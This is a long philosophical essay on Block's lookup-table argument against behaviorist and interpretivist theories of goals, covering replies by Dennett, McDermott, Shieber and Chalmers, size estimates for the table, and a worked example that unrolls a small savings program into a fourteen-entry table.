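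Ben-Yami similarly compares the lookup-table machine to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who stands under Roxane's balcony and repeats the poetic answers that Cyrano whispers to him. Ben-Yami concludes that the machine has no more ability of its own than Christian has. Cameron replies that Christian listens to Cyrano and chooses to repeat his words, so an interpreter can describe what he is really doing. An interpreter can't describe the machine this way, because it doesn't listen to its programmers or decide to use their lines.

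Block supposes that a mnemonist, a man with a photographic memory like the one studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria, memorizes conversations written by a team of brilliant philosophers. He could then hold a brilliant philosophical conversation without being much of a philosopher. Someone who understands only English could do the same with memorized replies in Chinese. If the mnemonist recited replies from Clara's table, he would not be expressing her concern for the client, but he would have goals of his own, such as getting the words right. He would also eat, get bored and talk to his family, and his behavior as a whole would be best understood as that of a man who is reciting.

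This case may also partly explain why people resist crediting the table with a mind. Cameron, following Child, suggests that they imagine someone consciously consulting a list, judge correctly that this person does not think the thoughts on it, and then apply that judgment to the machine. But nobody in the machine consults anything. Its searching happens below the level at which it might have thoughts, much as people are unaware of many of the processes in their own brains. This is a good reason not to rely on the mnemonist when judging the table, but it does not answer Block's main objection that the processing is too simple, whether or not anyone is aware of it.

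### Simulated brains and a body run from Mars

The next case keeps the perfect behavior but removes the stored replies. Block imagines a robot whose computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body, and calculates how they would move as light and sound reach you. The robot then does whatever your body would have done. Nobody thought of its replies in advance, and a longer conversation only means solving the same equations more times, so the robot doesn't need the enormous number of entries a table would. Block thinks that when the robot behaves as you do when doing philosophy, it is computing trajectories to mimic someone doing philosophy rather than doing philosophy itself.

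Block gives two variants, one that simulates your neurons and one that uses a theory of your psychology. To make the second more vivid, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot for your favorite philosopher, it says "Heraclitus" because the tiny person, who understands neither the question nor the answer, has deduced that you would make that noise. Cameron objects that the tiny person is only part of the mechanism, so their ignorance shows nothing about what the whole robot thinks.

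These robots are much weaker counterexamples to interpretivism than the table. If the particles are Clara's, the computer's later states depend on its earlier ones in a pattern that follows how her memories and concerns affect one another. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson denied that the table has beliefs because it lacks this kind of dependence, so someone who agrees with them about the table could still credit the robot with Clara's goals. Block says only that the robots are "arguably" unintelligent and that his case for this is incomplete. He also sees that his own theory would be affected, because if the robots and the table all lack intelligence, they probably share no interesting kind of processing, so "very simple steps over an enormous memory" cannot be the general explanation of why they lack it.

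In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagines a living human body with no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, in which Martians have stored a vast but finite number of conditionals saying what a typical human would do, given any past history and current stimulation. The computer can make the body behave as a person would in any circumstances. Peacocke calls the body "just a Martian marionette" and says it has no beliefs or desires.

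The example changes several things at once: the body is human, the computer is far away, and Martians programmed it. Byrne argues that the distance and the Martians should not matter. Making the computer small enough to fit inside the skull should not change our considered opinion about the body's mental life. If the Martians' minds did matter, an interpreter would first have to find out whether the Martians were thinkers. They might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and the interpreter might never reach an answer. Without these details, Peacocke's example is a human body with something very like a lookup table in place of a brain. Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict on it debatable.

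In a reply that Cameron quotes, Dennett says the answer depends on how many bodies the computer controls. If it runs only this one, the body belongs to a person whose silicon brain is in an unusual place. If it coordinates several, the Martian program is the real agent, and the bodies' apparent beliefs and desires are part of its act. A body that was kind to everyone it met might then be serving a plan that nobody could detect by watching that body alone. Cameron complains that Dennett ignores the feature Peacocke cared about most, which is that no states of the body and computer are related to one another as beliefs, memories and intentions are.

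Cameron nevertheless agrees with Dennett that both the marionette and Block's machine can be thinkers, though strange ones, and so would reject line 3. Cameron notes that people have often wrongly denied minds to those who seemed different, including people of other races, and suggests that our intuitions might change if we spent a long time with such a being and it made us laugh or took revenge for an insult. Our intuitions may well change, but more time would only give us more of the convincing behavior that Block already grants, so the change would not show that such behavior is enough for having a mind.

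## Whether a machine that cannot be built can refute the theory

Clara's table could never be built, because it is too large to fit in the universe. An interpretivist who agrees that the table has no goals can therefore ask why it should count against a theory of actual minds. Whether this reply works depends on how far the table is from being possible to build, and on whether interpretivism is a claim about every conceivable system or only about systems that could exist.

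### How large the table would be

Block himself raises the problem that the machine could not be built. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller, because only the judge's sentences multiply its branches, but if the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

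McDermott starts with a single message from the judge, of up to 500 characters. With the 95 characters on a keyboard, including the space, there are about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. McDermott therefore limits the judge to 85 words, mostly from a dictionary of the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. By a crude estimate, this leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for one turn.

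The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ meters, and storing information on a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The replies to the judge's first message alone would therefore outnumber the places to store them by a factor of more than 10¹⁸². For a conversation of fifty exchanges, McDermott gives the size of the whole tree as (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, "or about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes". The correct product is 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

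Block suggests several ways to shrink the machine. The judge could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The programmers could imitate someone who gets bored, loses track of the conversation or rambles regardless of the question, since many real people would do that in a long test. They could also combine a small number of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. Block admits that these methods only delay the combinatorial explosion, but thinks they might delay it long enough for the machine to match human conversation.

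That seems optimistic. If the judge could choose among only a million messages at each turn, the tree would pass 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ entries on the thirty-first turn. McDermott also points out that the tricks change the kind of machine. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A full tree needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. A program that stores the name and inserts it when needed can use the same branches for all of them, but it is no longer just a lookup table, because its later replies use information stored from the conversation. McDermott argues that nobody has proposed a realistic way to make the tree much smaller without doing serious research on how to represent knowledge and follow a conversation. As the machine approaches a size someone could build, it becomes less obvious that nothing in it thinks.

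### Logical and lawful possibility

Block's main reply is that the machine's size doesn't matter, because his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. The machine doesn't have to be nomologically possible, meaning allowed by the actual laws of nature. Behaviorists meant to say what intelligence is, and an account of that kind has to be right even about logically possible machines that the laws of nature rule out.

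Defining a machine as something that eventually stops without power would be a mistake, even though every machine that anyone will ever build does stop. A perpetual motion machine would never stop, and it would still be a machine, although the laws of physics rule it out. In the same way, a lookup table that breaks the laws of physics could show that having a goal does not consist in behaving a certain way.

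An interpretivist might answer that the theory is closer to a scientific hypothesis than to a definition. Block asks what evidence could support the hypothesis that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly. He considers whether scientists could accept it as a background principle because theories that include it do well. In 1981 he saw no sign that such theories did well, and he took behaviorist psychology as a sign of the opposite. Dennett's interpretivism is in a better position because the intentional stance predicts much of what people do. But this success supports using the stance, which a realist about inner representations can also do. It gives little support to the further claim that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

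The interpretivist could retreat to claiming only that, under the actual laws of nature, anything that behaves in the right way has the corresponding goals, and anything with those goals can behave in that way. Block considers the same move for intelligence in a footnote and sees three possible reasons for such a correlation.

- It could be a basic law of nature, with no further explanation. Block thinks this is obviously wrong.
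- Intelligence and the capacity could be the same thing. But then neither could exist without the other under any laws, so a merely possible table would again be a counterexample.
- Some mechanism could explain the correlation. For instance, intelligence might require a certain cognitive structure, and every creature with that structure might be able to reply sensibly. Block argues that intelligence would then be the structure and not the capacity.

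The last of these is the most plausible for goals and the most awkward for an interpretivist. If good conduct accompanies good goals because some inner structure produces the conduct, it is natural to conclude that having the goals consists in having that structure.

Block also doubts that the table is physically impossible. If matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Shieber replies that physics rules this out because, according to the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside divides.

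Block also answers that breaking the laws of physics need not mean breaking the laws of psychology. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, people might still think just as they do now. People with ordinary minds could also live in a world with room for the table, and there the table would reply sensibly without being intelligent. So the connection between sensible replies and intelligence cannot be a law of psychology either. One could object that a world where brute storage works so well would have different laws of thought. Block replies that only the ways of simulating thought would be different, since the table would not think there either. This reply begs the question against someone who believes the table thinks, but it is fair against an interpretivist who agrees that the table doesn't think and objects only that it can't exist.

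Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing by denying that he meant to define thinking. In a passage that McDermott quotes, they say he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks, so a table that could not exist here does not refute him. McDermott does not see what difference other possible worlds make. They make a large difference to an interpretivist, because a rule that holds only in the actual world can be completely reliable here without being an account of what it is to have a goal.

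### Magnets, cow-sharks and a brain of sawdust

The philosophers Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne pressed this issue against Dennett in "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". They asked what makes it true that something has a belief, and distinguished two kinds of answer. A reductive answer explains what underlies belief in the actual world, while a conceptual answer must hold in every logically possible world. If behavior is the conceptual answer, Blockhead, the robot version of Block's machine, has beliefs. Otherwise, inner structure matters in a way Dennett had seemed to deny.

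In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) begins by questioning the method. The Blockhead example imitates an experiment by holding outward behavior constant and reducing inner structure almost to nothing, but its only result is what people find intuitive. Such cases are also easy to invent. Suppose a cow gave birth to something exactly like a shark, atom for atom. A biologist asked whether it was a shark would take the question for a labored joke. Dennett denies that sharks, or beliefs, have the kind of essence that would settle such cases.

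Dennett's main comparison is with magnets. One could define magnets as things that attract iron, or as things whose atoms' magnetic fields line up. Suppose someone asked physicists whether to call something a magnet if it attracted iron but its atoms' fields did not line up. Dennett thinks they would reply that, if they found such a thing, they would have much more important things to worry about than what to call it. Their whole understanding of magnets depends on the two features going together, so they would revise the science first and settle the terminology afterward.

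Physicists have met a similar case. A coil of wire carrying a current attracts iron even without a magnetized core. They call it an electromagnet, which suits Dennett's view that the words can be sorted out later. But they also wanted to know what the coil and the bar magnet had in common, and found that both produce a magnetic field. Dennett's comparison is a good reason not to worry about the word "goal", but a weaker reason not to ask what, if anything, Clara and her table have in common besides their replies.

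Dennett accepts that inner structure matters. He had already written that a brain full of sawdust or jello "could not sustain beliefs", because something inside has to be able to change state when a belief changes. In *Get Real* he asks whether this gives his critics everything they wanted, and whether "could not" expresses a conceptual truth or a law of nature. He answers that he means "serious necessities". If he ever met a plausible believer that violated them, he would not worry about what to call it, since "my whole theory of mind will be sunk".

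Dennett expects that finding an actual lookup table that conversed like Clara would refute his theory. This concedes more than it may seem to, because in *True Believers* he had said that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. If he meant this to cover every describable system, the table would just be one more believer. His theory must therefore include a claim about how systems that behave like believers are built, and only an actual counterexample could refute that claim.

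Dennett also accepts that a table of clever replies with no intelligence behind it is logically possible, but he insists that "in our world" only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing test. In the same essay he argues that looking up prepared answers can itself be intelligent, using a navigator's tables and Oscar Wilde's wit as examples. He does not concede that belief consists in having the right structure. People could predict one another from behavior long before they knew anything about brains, so he thinks a theory should start with that success and then look for the structures that explain it. He thinks we would have started with the structures instead if we had found similar "belief-boxes" in human heads and in redwood trees, where they did nothing.

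Another example from *Get Real* shows how much Dennett relies on the table being impossible. Tweedledum and Tweedledee recognize faces by different methods, one by checking a list of features and the other by considering the whole face at once. In practice, they would make different mistakes and so have different beliefs. But Dennett says that if, "contrary to plausibility", the two methods gave exactly the same results under all experimental conditions, the difference would be interesting physiology, too fine-grained to count as psychology.

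By the same reasoning, if Clara and her table gave the same replies under all conditions, they would differ only in physiology. That is hard to reconcile with the remark about sawdust, unless some inner differences are too large to ignore. Dennett admits that his critics have probably found a contradiction in what he had said about behaviorism, and adds that it is "not a big deal" where one draws the line between physiology and psychology. That is true as long as large inner differences always show up somewhere in behavior. If one did not, an interpretivist would have to either treat it as mere physiology or admit that behavior does not settle everything.

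### Sensible replies without an explosion

Dennett had also tried to exclude the table more directly. In 1978, responding to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati, he proposed adding a condition to the behaviorist's definition. According to Block, Dennett accepts the amended version, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly "in a way that averts exponential explosion of search".

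The idea comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources a task requires. In the toy table with ten possible messages, every extra turn made the table about ten times larger. Shieber points out that the storage explodes here but the search does not, since a machine using the tree follows only one branch at each turn. He therefore restates the condition to say that the system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

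An interpretivist could say the same about goals. A system would have the goals that the best interpretation of its behavior assigns to it, unless it produced that behavior by looking up replies stored for every possible history. This condition would exclude Clara's table but not Clara.

Block replies with a dilemma about the word "averts", which could mean either that the system postpones the explosion for long enough or that it avoids the explosion altogether. Suppose a chess program examines every line of play, with thirty legal moves at each point. It has to consider 810,000 lines to look four moves ahead, and about 656 billion to look eight ahead. A program that stops at four has only postponed the explosion, but it may still play reasonable chess.

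Block argues that if a system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion, his machine may count as intelligent, because some version of it might last through a reasonable test. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, he argues, people may not count as intelligent, because human minds may also use methods that work well enough on the tasks people face but would explode on longer ones.

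The dilemma is less serious for Shieber's version of the condition. Human reasoning may well involve searches that would become unmanageably large if people carried them further. But a person does not need a larger brain for a two-hour conversation than for a one-hour one, so people can satisfy a limit on storage even if they would fail a limit on search. The table could satisfy the storage limit only if it could get through a reasonable test with the storage available, and the estimates of its size make that very unlikely.

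Block also objects that the amendment is ad hoc. Someone who adds a condition just to exclude one counterexample cannot know whether another will turn up, and Block thinks the robot that simulates your particles is already another, since it could meet the amended condition. Shieber answers that the condition is not ad hoc, because it forbids memorizing the replies, and memorization is what makes the table seem unintelligent. He adds that Block told him in 2002 that the paper's remarks about simulating a person went too far, even if their hedges kept them literally true.

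Block's other charge is harder to answer. The amendment is a condition on how a system produces its behavior, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. In a universe with enough room for Clara's table, the amended view implies that Clara has goals and the table does not, although both would give the same replies to every possible message. Something other than behavior must make the difference. This internal condition is weak and allows nearly every way of building a mind, but an interpretivist who accepts it has given up the claim that the right behavior is enough for having goals.

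### Ruling out a table by testing

Shieber argues that behavior alone can show that a system meets a condition on what happens inside it. If he is right, an interpretivist who accepts such a condition need not look inside the system to check it before attributing goals. Shieber grants that a lookup table could in principle pass a Turing test, but argues that in the actual universe even a short test can rule one out.

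The argument borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose Peter claims to know that two complicated networks are different, rather than the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria secretly picks one, redraws it at random, and asks Peter which one it was. He can work out the answer every time if the networks are different, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right *k* times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ. Victoria never gets a logical proof, but the chance of guessing correctly thirty times in a row is less than one in a billion.

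Shieber uses similar reasoning to infer a general capacity from a sample of replies. Suppose a machine counts as having the capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of messages. The judge draws *k* sequences at random, and the machine does well on at least three quarters of them. A machine without the capacity would do this with probability less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

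We can now calculate how much storage a table with this capacity would need. A machine could store the answers to the tests it faced in very little space, but the table needs answers to half of everything the judge might have said.

1. Assume that a region can hold at most one bit for each cubic Planck length, or about 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic meter.
2. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic meters. It can therefore hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.
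3. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from those before them. So there are about 2ⁿ likely English texts of *n* characters.
4. 2ⁿ passes 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670, which is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

Strictly, only the judge's words count toward the required length, because the table needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the machine talks as much as the judge does, the test has to last between one and two minutes. The result also depends little on the physics. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the required length would still be only about 4,000 characters, or 800 words. Estimates based on the holographic principle lower the limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

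The computer scientist Hector Levesque gives a simpler example in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). A table of the sums of any twenty ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many to store, because each number has 10¹⁰ possible values. Anyone who can reliably add up such lists must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers. But a pocket calculator can also add up twenty numbers, and nobody thinks it wants anything. Ruling out a table shows that a system works out its answers somehow, but it doesn't show that the system has a mind or goals.

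Shieber claims only that Block's argument does not undermine the Turing test as a test of intelligence, and leaves open that some other argument might. In an older exchange that he discusses, James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the test is good inductive evidence of thinking, and Stalker replied that a machine's success is better explained by its following a particular computational procedure. The size of the table rules out one such procedure, but Stalker's objection applies to every other program too, so it remains in dispute.

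The argument also depends on how the judge chooses the questions. If the judge keeps to topics the programmers prepared for, a small table may do very well, and the transcript will look as good as one from a fair test. Shieber compares this with a "cooked demo" and concludes that a transcript is convincing only to someone who knows the questions were unpredictable. For AI models, this means a high score on published questions is much weaker evidence against memorization than the same score on questions the testers have just invented.

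Even a fair test is better evidence about memorization than about goals. Neither Clara nor the adviser who is kind only to earn a bonus is a lookup table, so we cannot tell them apart by ruling out lookup tables.

Some lookup tables are small enough for anyone to build. If a machine can receive only ten different messages and always restarts after three turns, 1,110 entries cover everything that can happen to it. Suppose the machine controls a hospital bed, the messages come from ten buttons, and a nurse has written the best response to every sequence. The machine then behaves ideally in every situation it can encounter. An interpretivist cannot object that this machine is impossible, but could accept that it has some very simple goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that many interpretationist theories do attribute beliefs and desires to systems simpler than language agents, including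 some that produce no language. Alternatively, the interpretivist could say that such limited behavior is just as easy to explain without mentioning goals.

The size argument therefore supports the claim that, in the actual universe, good replies to a long and unpredictable conversation are evidence that a system is not just looking them up. It does not rescue the sufficiency claim, because if the table would lack goals in a universe with room for it, then having goals does not consist in replying well.

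### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

An interpretivist could also keep the behavioral condition but make it a condition for something other than belief or desire. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the language models people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if people can interpret its behavior as that of a system that believes it, and quasi-desires work in the same way. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) explains that this is exactly how an interpretivist defines belief. But the interpretivist offers a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means. Congdon finds the new words useful for saying, for example, that Anthropic's model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare, without settling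 whether it really believes anything.

On this definition, Clara's table quasi-desires that its clients do well, and so do Irene's table and the table that came into existence by chance. Block's argument does not refute this, because nobody is claiming that a quasi-desire is a desire. Whether the table could exist also no longer matters. But the definition avoids Block's objection only because it does not explain what it is to have a goal, which interpretivism was meant to do.

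*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, treats quasi-beliefs as a starting point. According to the paper, behavior can show that a system has quasi-beliefs but not whether they are genuine beliefs, unless one already holds that the behavioral profile is all there is to assess. The paper is also cautious about language models because developers train them to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, whereas an animal that shows signs of pain did not acquire them by imitating other creatures in pain. A model's resemblance to a believer is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same resemblance in an animal.

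*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) introduces the related idea of "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. A thermostat may have no beliefs or desires, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers wants researchers to produce running logs of such states in AI systems. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80 percent chance of winning, then the goal of making that move.

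Quasi-beliefs depend only on behavior, but these logs would draw on everything about how a system computes, including a neural network's internal activity. It is hard to see what a log of Clara's table could contain, because the machine only finds the entry that matches the client's message. It doesn't judge the client's debts or compare one reply with another. A log of a program that worked out its advice might record both steps, even if its replies were identical to the table's. Chalmers also thinks that words like "belief" cover several notions, so disputes about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. On that view, two people who disagree about whether the table has goals may be using different notions, and could still agree about everything the table does and how it does it.

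For many practical purposes, a quasi-desire would be enough. A client who follows the table's advice does just as well whether the table desires his welfare or only quasi-desires it. The difference may matter more to anyone who wonders whether the system itself can be harmed, or who wants the goal to explain why the advice is good. Saying that the table quasi-desires its clients' welfare describes the pattern in its replies, but the pattern is still there because Clara, or Irene, or chance put those replies in the table. A quasi-desire is also no easier to establish from tests than a desire, since both depend on what a system would do in situations nobody has tried.

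## Whether a table of precomputed answers carries the goals behind them

Clara worked out every answer in her table before any client asked for it. Dennett argues that such precomputation is often a sign of careful thought. It can also look like a way of avoiding thought, which may be part of why people deny that the table has a mind. McDermott goes further than Dennett, arguing that if a computer model of a person would have a mind, so would a table made from that model. If either argument also works for goals, the table is no counterexample to interpretivism, because it would have exactly the goals its behavior suggests.

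### Stored answers as foresight

Dennett's examples in *Get Real* are people who plan ahead. Dieters who know their own weakness arrange to be in places without snacks, so that they never have to decide whether to eat one. In an example Dennett takes from John Stuart Mill, a ship's navigator goes to sea with a book in which someone has already solved the hard problems of spherical trigonometry and the motion of the stars. When he finds the ship's position by mechanically looking up numbers, this is evidence of foresight, not mindlessness.

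Dennett also imagines learning that Oscar Wilde lay awake most nights preparing replies to questions people might ask him. Wilde polished several dozen witticisms a night and memorized them with an index, so that he could produce the right one without a pause. The jokes would still be his, though his reputation might suffer. Dennett argues that every intelligent response takes laborious research and development, and that it matters little when this work is done as long as the response arrives on time. So if a contestant in a Turing test turned out to be using a giant lookup table, an intelligent agent could still be responsible for its replies. He adds that we might inspect the machine and still be unsure who that agent was.

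This doubt matters because Dennett's point could support either the conclusion that some agent's goals explain the table's contents or the conclusion that the table itself has those goals. The navigator wants to reach port, and perhaps whoever calculated the tables did too, but the book does not. In Wilde's case, the stored answers and the goals do belong to the same individual, but he also remembers writing the jokes, listens for his chance to use them, and hopes to amuse the company. If he had loaded the jokes into a machine and left, its replies would still reflect his wish to amuse, but nothing in the example suggests that the machine would share that wish.

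Dennett therefore gives a good reason to say that Clara's real concern for clients shaped the advice in her table, but the interpretivist needs the table itself to have that concern.

### McDermott's ground rules

McDermott's argument concerns the table itself and starts from three ground rules about what the table is and where it could have come from.

The table must have an entry for every conversation history the judge could produce. McDermott suspects that many people who accept Block's argument are picturing an ordinary chatbot, made ten times longer to survive a longer interview. Nobody has any reason to think such a program could pass, and its failure or success would show nothing about Block's machine.

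People cannot be allowed to compile the table by acting out every conversation, although Block and everyone after him pictured it being made that way. McDermott begins with an actor who takes the test live, pretending to be Aunt Bertha over a text line. The judge is obviously talking to the actor. Suppose instead that about 10³⁶⁷ actors, one for each message the judge could type next, each record a reply before the judge types anything. The machine plays back the recording that fits, and the actors start on the next message. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. About 10⁷³⁴ actors could stay two messages ahead, and enough actors could record replies for every possible conversation before the test began. McDermott denies that there is any "credible boundary, even a fuzzy one" at which the delay becomes long enough for the judge to stop talking to the actors.

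Block denied that his machine is like a two-way radio, but McDermott considers a table compiled by actors to be a radio with a very long delay. By the same reasoning, someone who questions Clara's table is communicating with Clara after a delay.

McDermott's remaining rule is that a computational model of a person must be an open possibility, at least for everything except conscious experience. If no such model could exist, nobody could build the kind of machine Turing had in mind, and a special argument about tables would be unnecessary. Leaving experience aside also avoids a separate dispute about consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) that even functionalists do not claim a giant lookup table could be conscious. McDermott's rule covers beliefs and desires, which are what matter for goals.

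### Unrolling a person

If actors may not compile the table, something else must, and McDermott proposes a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Compilers often rearrange a program to make it faster, and one standard method is loop unrolling. Suppose a program repeats an action nine times, checking before each repetition whether any are left. It makes ten checks, the last of which tells it to stop. An unrolled version first checks whether at least three repetitions are left and, if so, performs the action three times in a row. This takes five checks instead of ten. If the compiler knows that the program will repeat the action exactly nine times, it can remove all the checks and write the action out nine times.

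McDermott applies the same idea to an accurate model of Aunt Bertha. The model runs in a loop where it reads a message, computes a reply from its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge, and waits for the next message. The test lasts an hour, so the loop can repeat only a limited number of times.

1. Replace the loop with one copy of its contents, followed by a loop with less time left.
2. After the instruction that reads the judge's message, add a separate branch for each of the roughly 10³⁶⁷ messages it could be.
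3. Within each branch, the message and the model's knowledge are now both fixed. Work out the reply and the updated knowledge in advance, and replace all the instructions for reacting with a single instruction to print that reply. If the model would have made a random choice, make it now.
4. Do the same for the next message in every branch, and continue until no time is left.
5. Rearrange the nested branches into one long list of the form "if the first message was this and the second was that, print this reply".

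The result is equivalent to Block's table. McDermott proves that a series of such steps exists for any model of this form, provided the test has a time limit. He also proves that every step is meaning-preserving, in the sense that the program gives the same replies to the same messages before and after it. The model's knowledge disappears along the way. The model starts with one stored fact recording that Bertha's husband is called Herb, and by the end no such fact remains, though the name "Herb" appears in a huge number of stored replies.

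McDermott then asks at which step the program stops being intelligent. If Bertha has a doctorate in mathematics, the model can discuss mathematics, and so can every later version of it, including the table. McDermott finds no step at which the mind could plausibly vanish, and concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table. In the paper's abstract, McDermott claims more cautiously that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

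### A program with fourteen answers

To see what happens to a goal during this process, suppose a program helps a client save 60 dollars. The client starts with 40 dollars. Once a week for three weeks, he sends the program the message "saved" if he has put away 10 dollars or "spent" if he has taken out 10 dollars.

```
target = 60
balance = 40
repeat 3 times:
    read message
    if message is "saved": add 10 to balance
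    if message is "spent": subtract 10 from balance
    gap = target - balance
    if gap is more than 0: print gap, "to go"
    otherwise: print "You have enough"
```

It would be generous to say that this program wants anything. But it does contain a representation of a target state, and it compares the client's situation with that target before every reply. Unrolling it and adding a branch for each possible message gives nested conditionals, which begin like this:

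```
read message 1
if message 1 is "saved":
    print "10 to go"
    read message 2
    if message 2 is "saved":
        print "You have enough"
        read message 3
        ...
    if message 2 is "spent":
        print "20 to go"
        ...
```

There are two possible histories after one message, four after two, and eight after three, so the finished table has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries.

| Messages so far | Stored reply |
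|---|---|
| saved | 10 to go |
| spent | 30 to go |
| saved, saved | You have enough |
| saved, spent | 20 to go |
| spent, saved | 20 to go |
| spent, spent | 40 to go |
| saved, saved, saved | You have enough |
| saved, saved, spent | 10 to go |
| saved, spent, saved | 10 to go |
| saved, spent, spent | 30 to go |
| spent, saved, saved | 10 to go |
| spent, saved, spent | 30 to go |
| spent, spent, saved | 30 to go |
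| spent, spent, spent | 50 to go |

The number 60 does not appear anywhere in the table, and nothing in the table subtracts one number from another. Unrolling the loop produces three copies of the comparison with the target, and adding the branches produces fourteen. McDermott's question has an answer for this program, because the comparison disappears when the compiler works out each reply in advance. The original program makes three comparisons in any conversation. The compiler makes fourteen when it builds the table, and using the table requires none.

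### What the steps preserve

The compiler can replace the fourteen comparisons one at a time. After the first replacement, thirteen branches still compare the client's balance with the target, so it would be strange to say that this change removed the program's goal. The same is true of the next replacement, and in Bertha's case there would be more than 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ of them. The full series could still remove the goal, even if no single replacement marks the point where it is lost.

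This is the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems always to leave a heap, yet taking grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain. In an interview with Marshall, in *Turing tests, Chinese rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian vagueness and Descartes*, Ben-Yami's solution is that when a concept has vague boundaries, what holds for a single step need not hold for many steps together. A child becomes an adult over several thousand days, though no single day makes the difference. "Having a goal" is surely at least as vague as "being a child", so McDermott would have to show that the series of steps does not cross even a vague boundary. In the savings program it appears to cross one, as fewer and fewer of the branches refer to the target.

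McDermott could answer that this series differs from removing grains of sand because each step preserves something exactly. That is true of the replies, which stay the same through a thousand steps if no single step changes them. But compilers preserve a program's results, not the work that produced them. If a program adds up the numbers from 1 to 100, a good compiler may replace the calculation with the number 5,050. The new program prints the right answer without adding. Block and the interpretivist disagree about whether having a goal is more like printing the right answer or more like adding, so a proof that the replies stay the same cannot settle their disagreement.

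McDermott gives another reason to think that the table keeps the model's mental states. The number of histories is finite, so one can list all those in which the model would have a given belief. In the savings program, the client has 50 dollars after "saved" and after three of the longer histories, and those are exactly the four entries that reply "10 to go". One could say that the table believes he has 50 dollars whenever it reaches one of them. McDermott notes that older attempts to define beliefs by behavior failed partly because nobody could complete the lists, which is possible here. This answers Chisholm's objection to behaviorism but not Block's, which was that even a complete list of what the machine would do leaves out how it does it.

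The method also works less well for goals than for beliefs. A belief about the client's balance corresponds to only some entries because the balance changes, but the target of saving 60 dollars is the same throughout, so that goal doesn't correspond to any particular group of entries. If the table has the goal at all, it is because of the pattern across all fourteen entries.

McDermott's ban on actors is also in tension with the way the compiler builds the table. To replace the model's reaction with a stored reply, the compiler normally has to find out what the model would say, which means doing much the same processing as the model. If that processing is thinking when the model does it, it is hard to see why it would not be thinking when the compiler does it. The table would then be a recording of the model's thoughts, just as the forbidden table is a recording of the actors' thoughts. McDermott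 can reply that the actors are other people, while the model is an earlier version of the same program, so the table is more like Wilde repeating his own jokes. But that comparison assumes that the model is still present in the table, as Wilde is when he repeats his jokes, and this is what McDermott set out to show.

McDermott is more convincing about why the table seems so obviously mindless. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compared the table to someone who finds square roots by looking them up. McDermott objects that this treats one part of a computer as if it were a person. After being asked three arithmetic problems, the table can give every reply that fits having been asked them, so in a clear sense it remembers them. In that sense it never remembers looking anything up, because no state of Bertha's mind, or of the model's, corresponds to such a memory.

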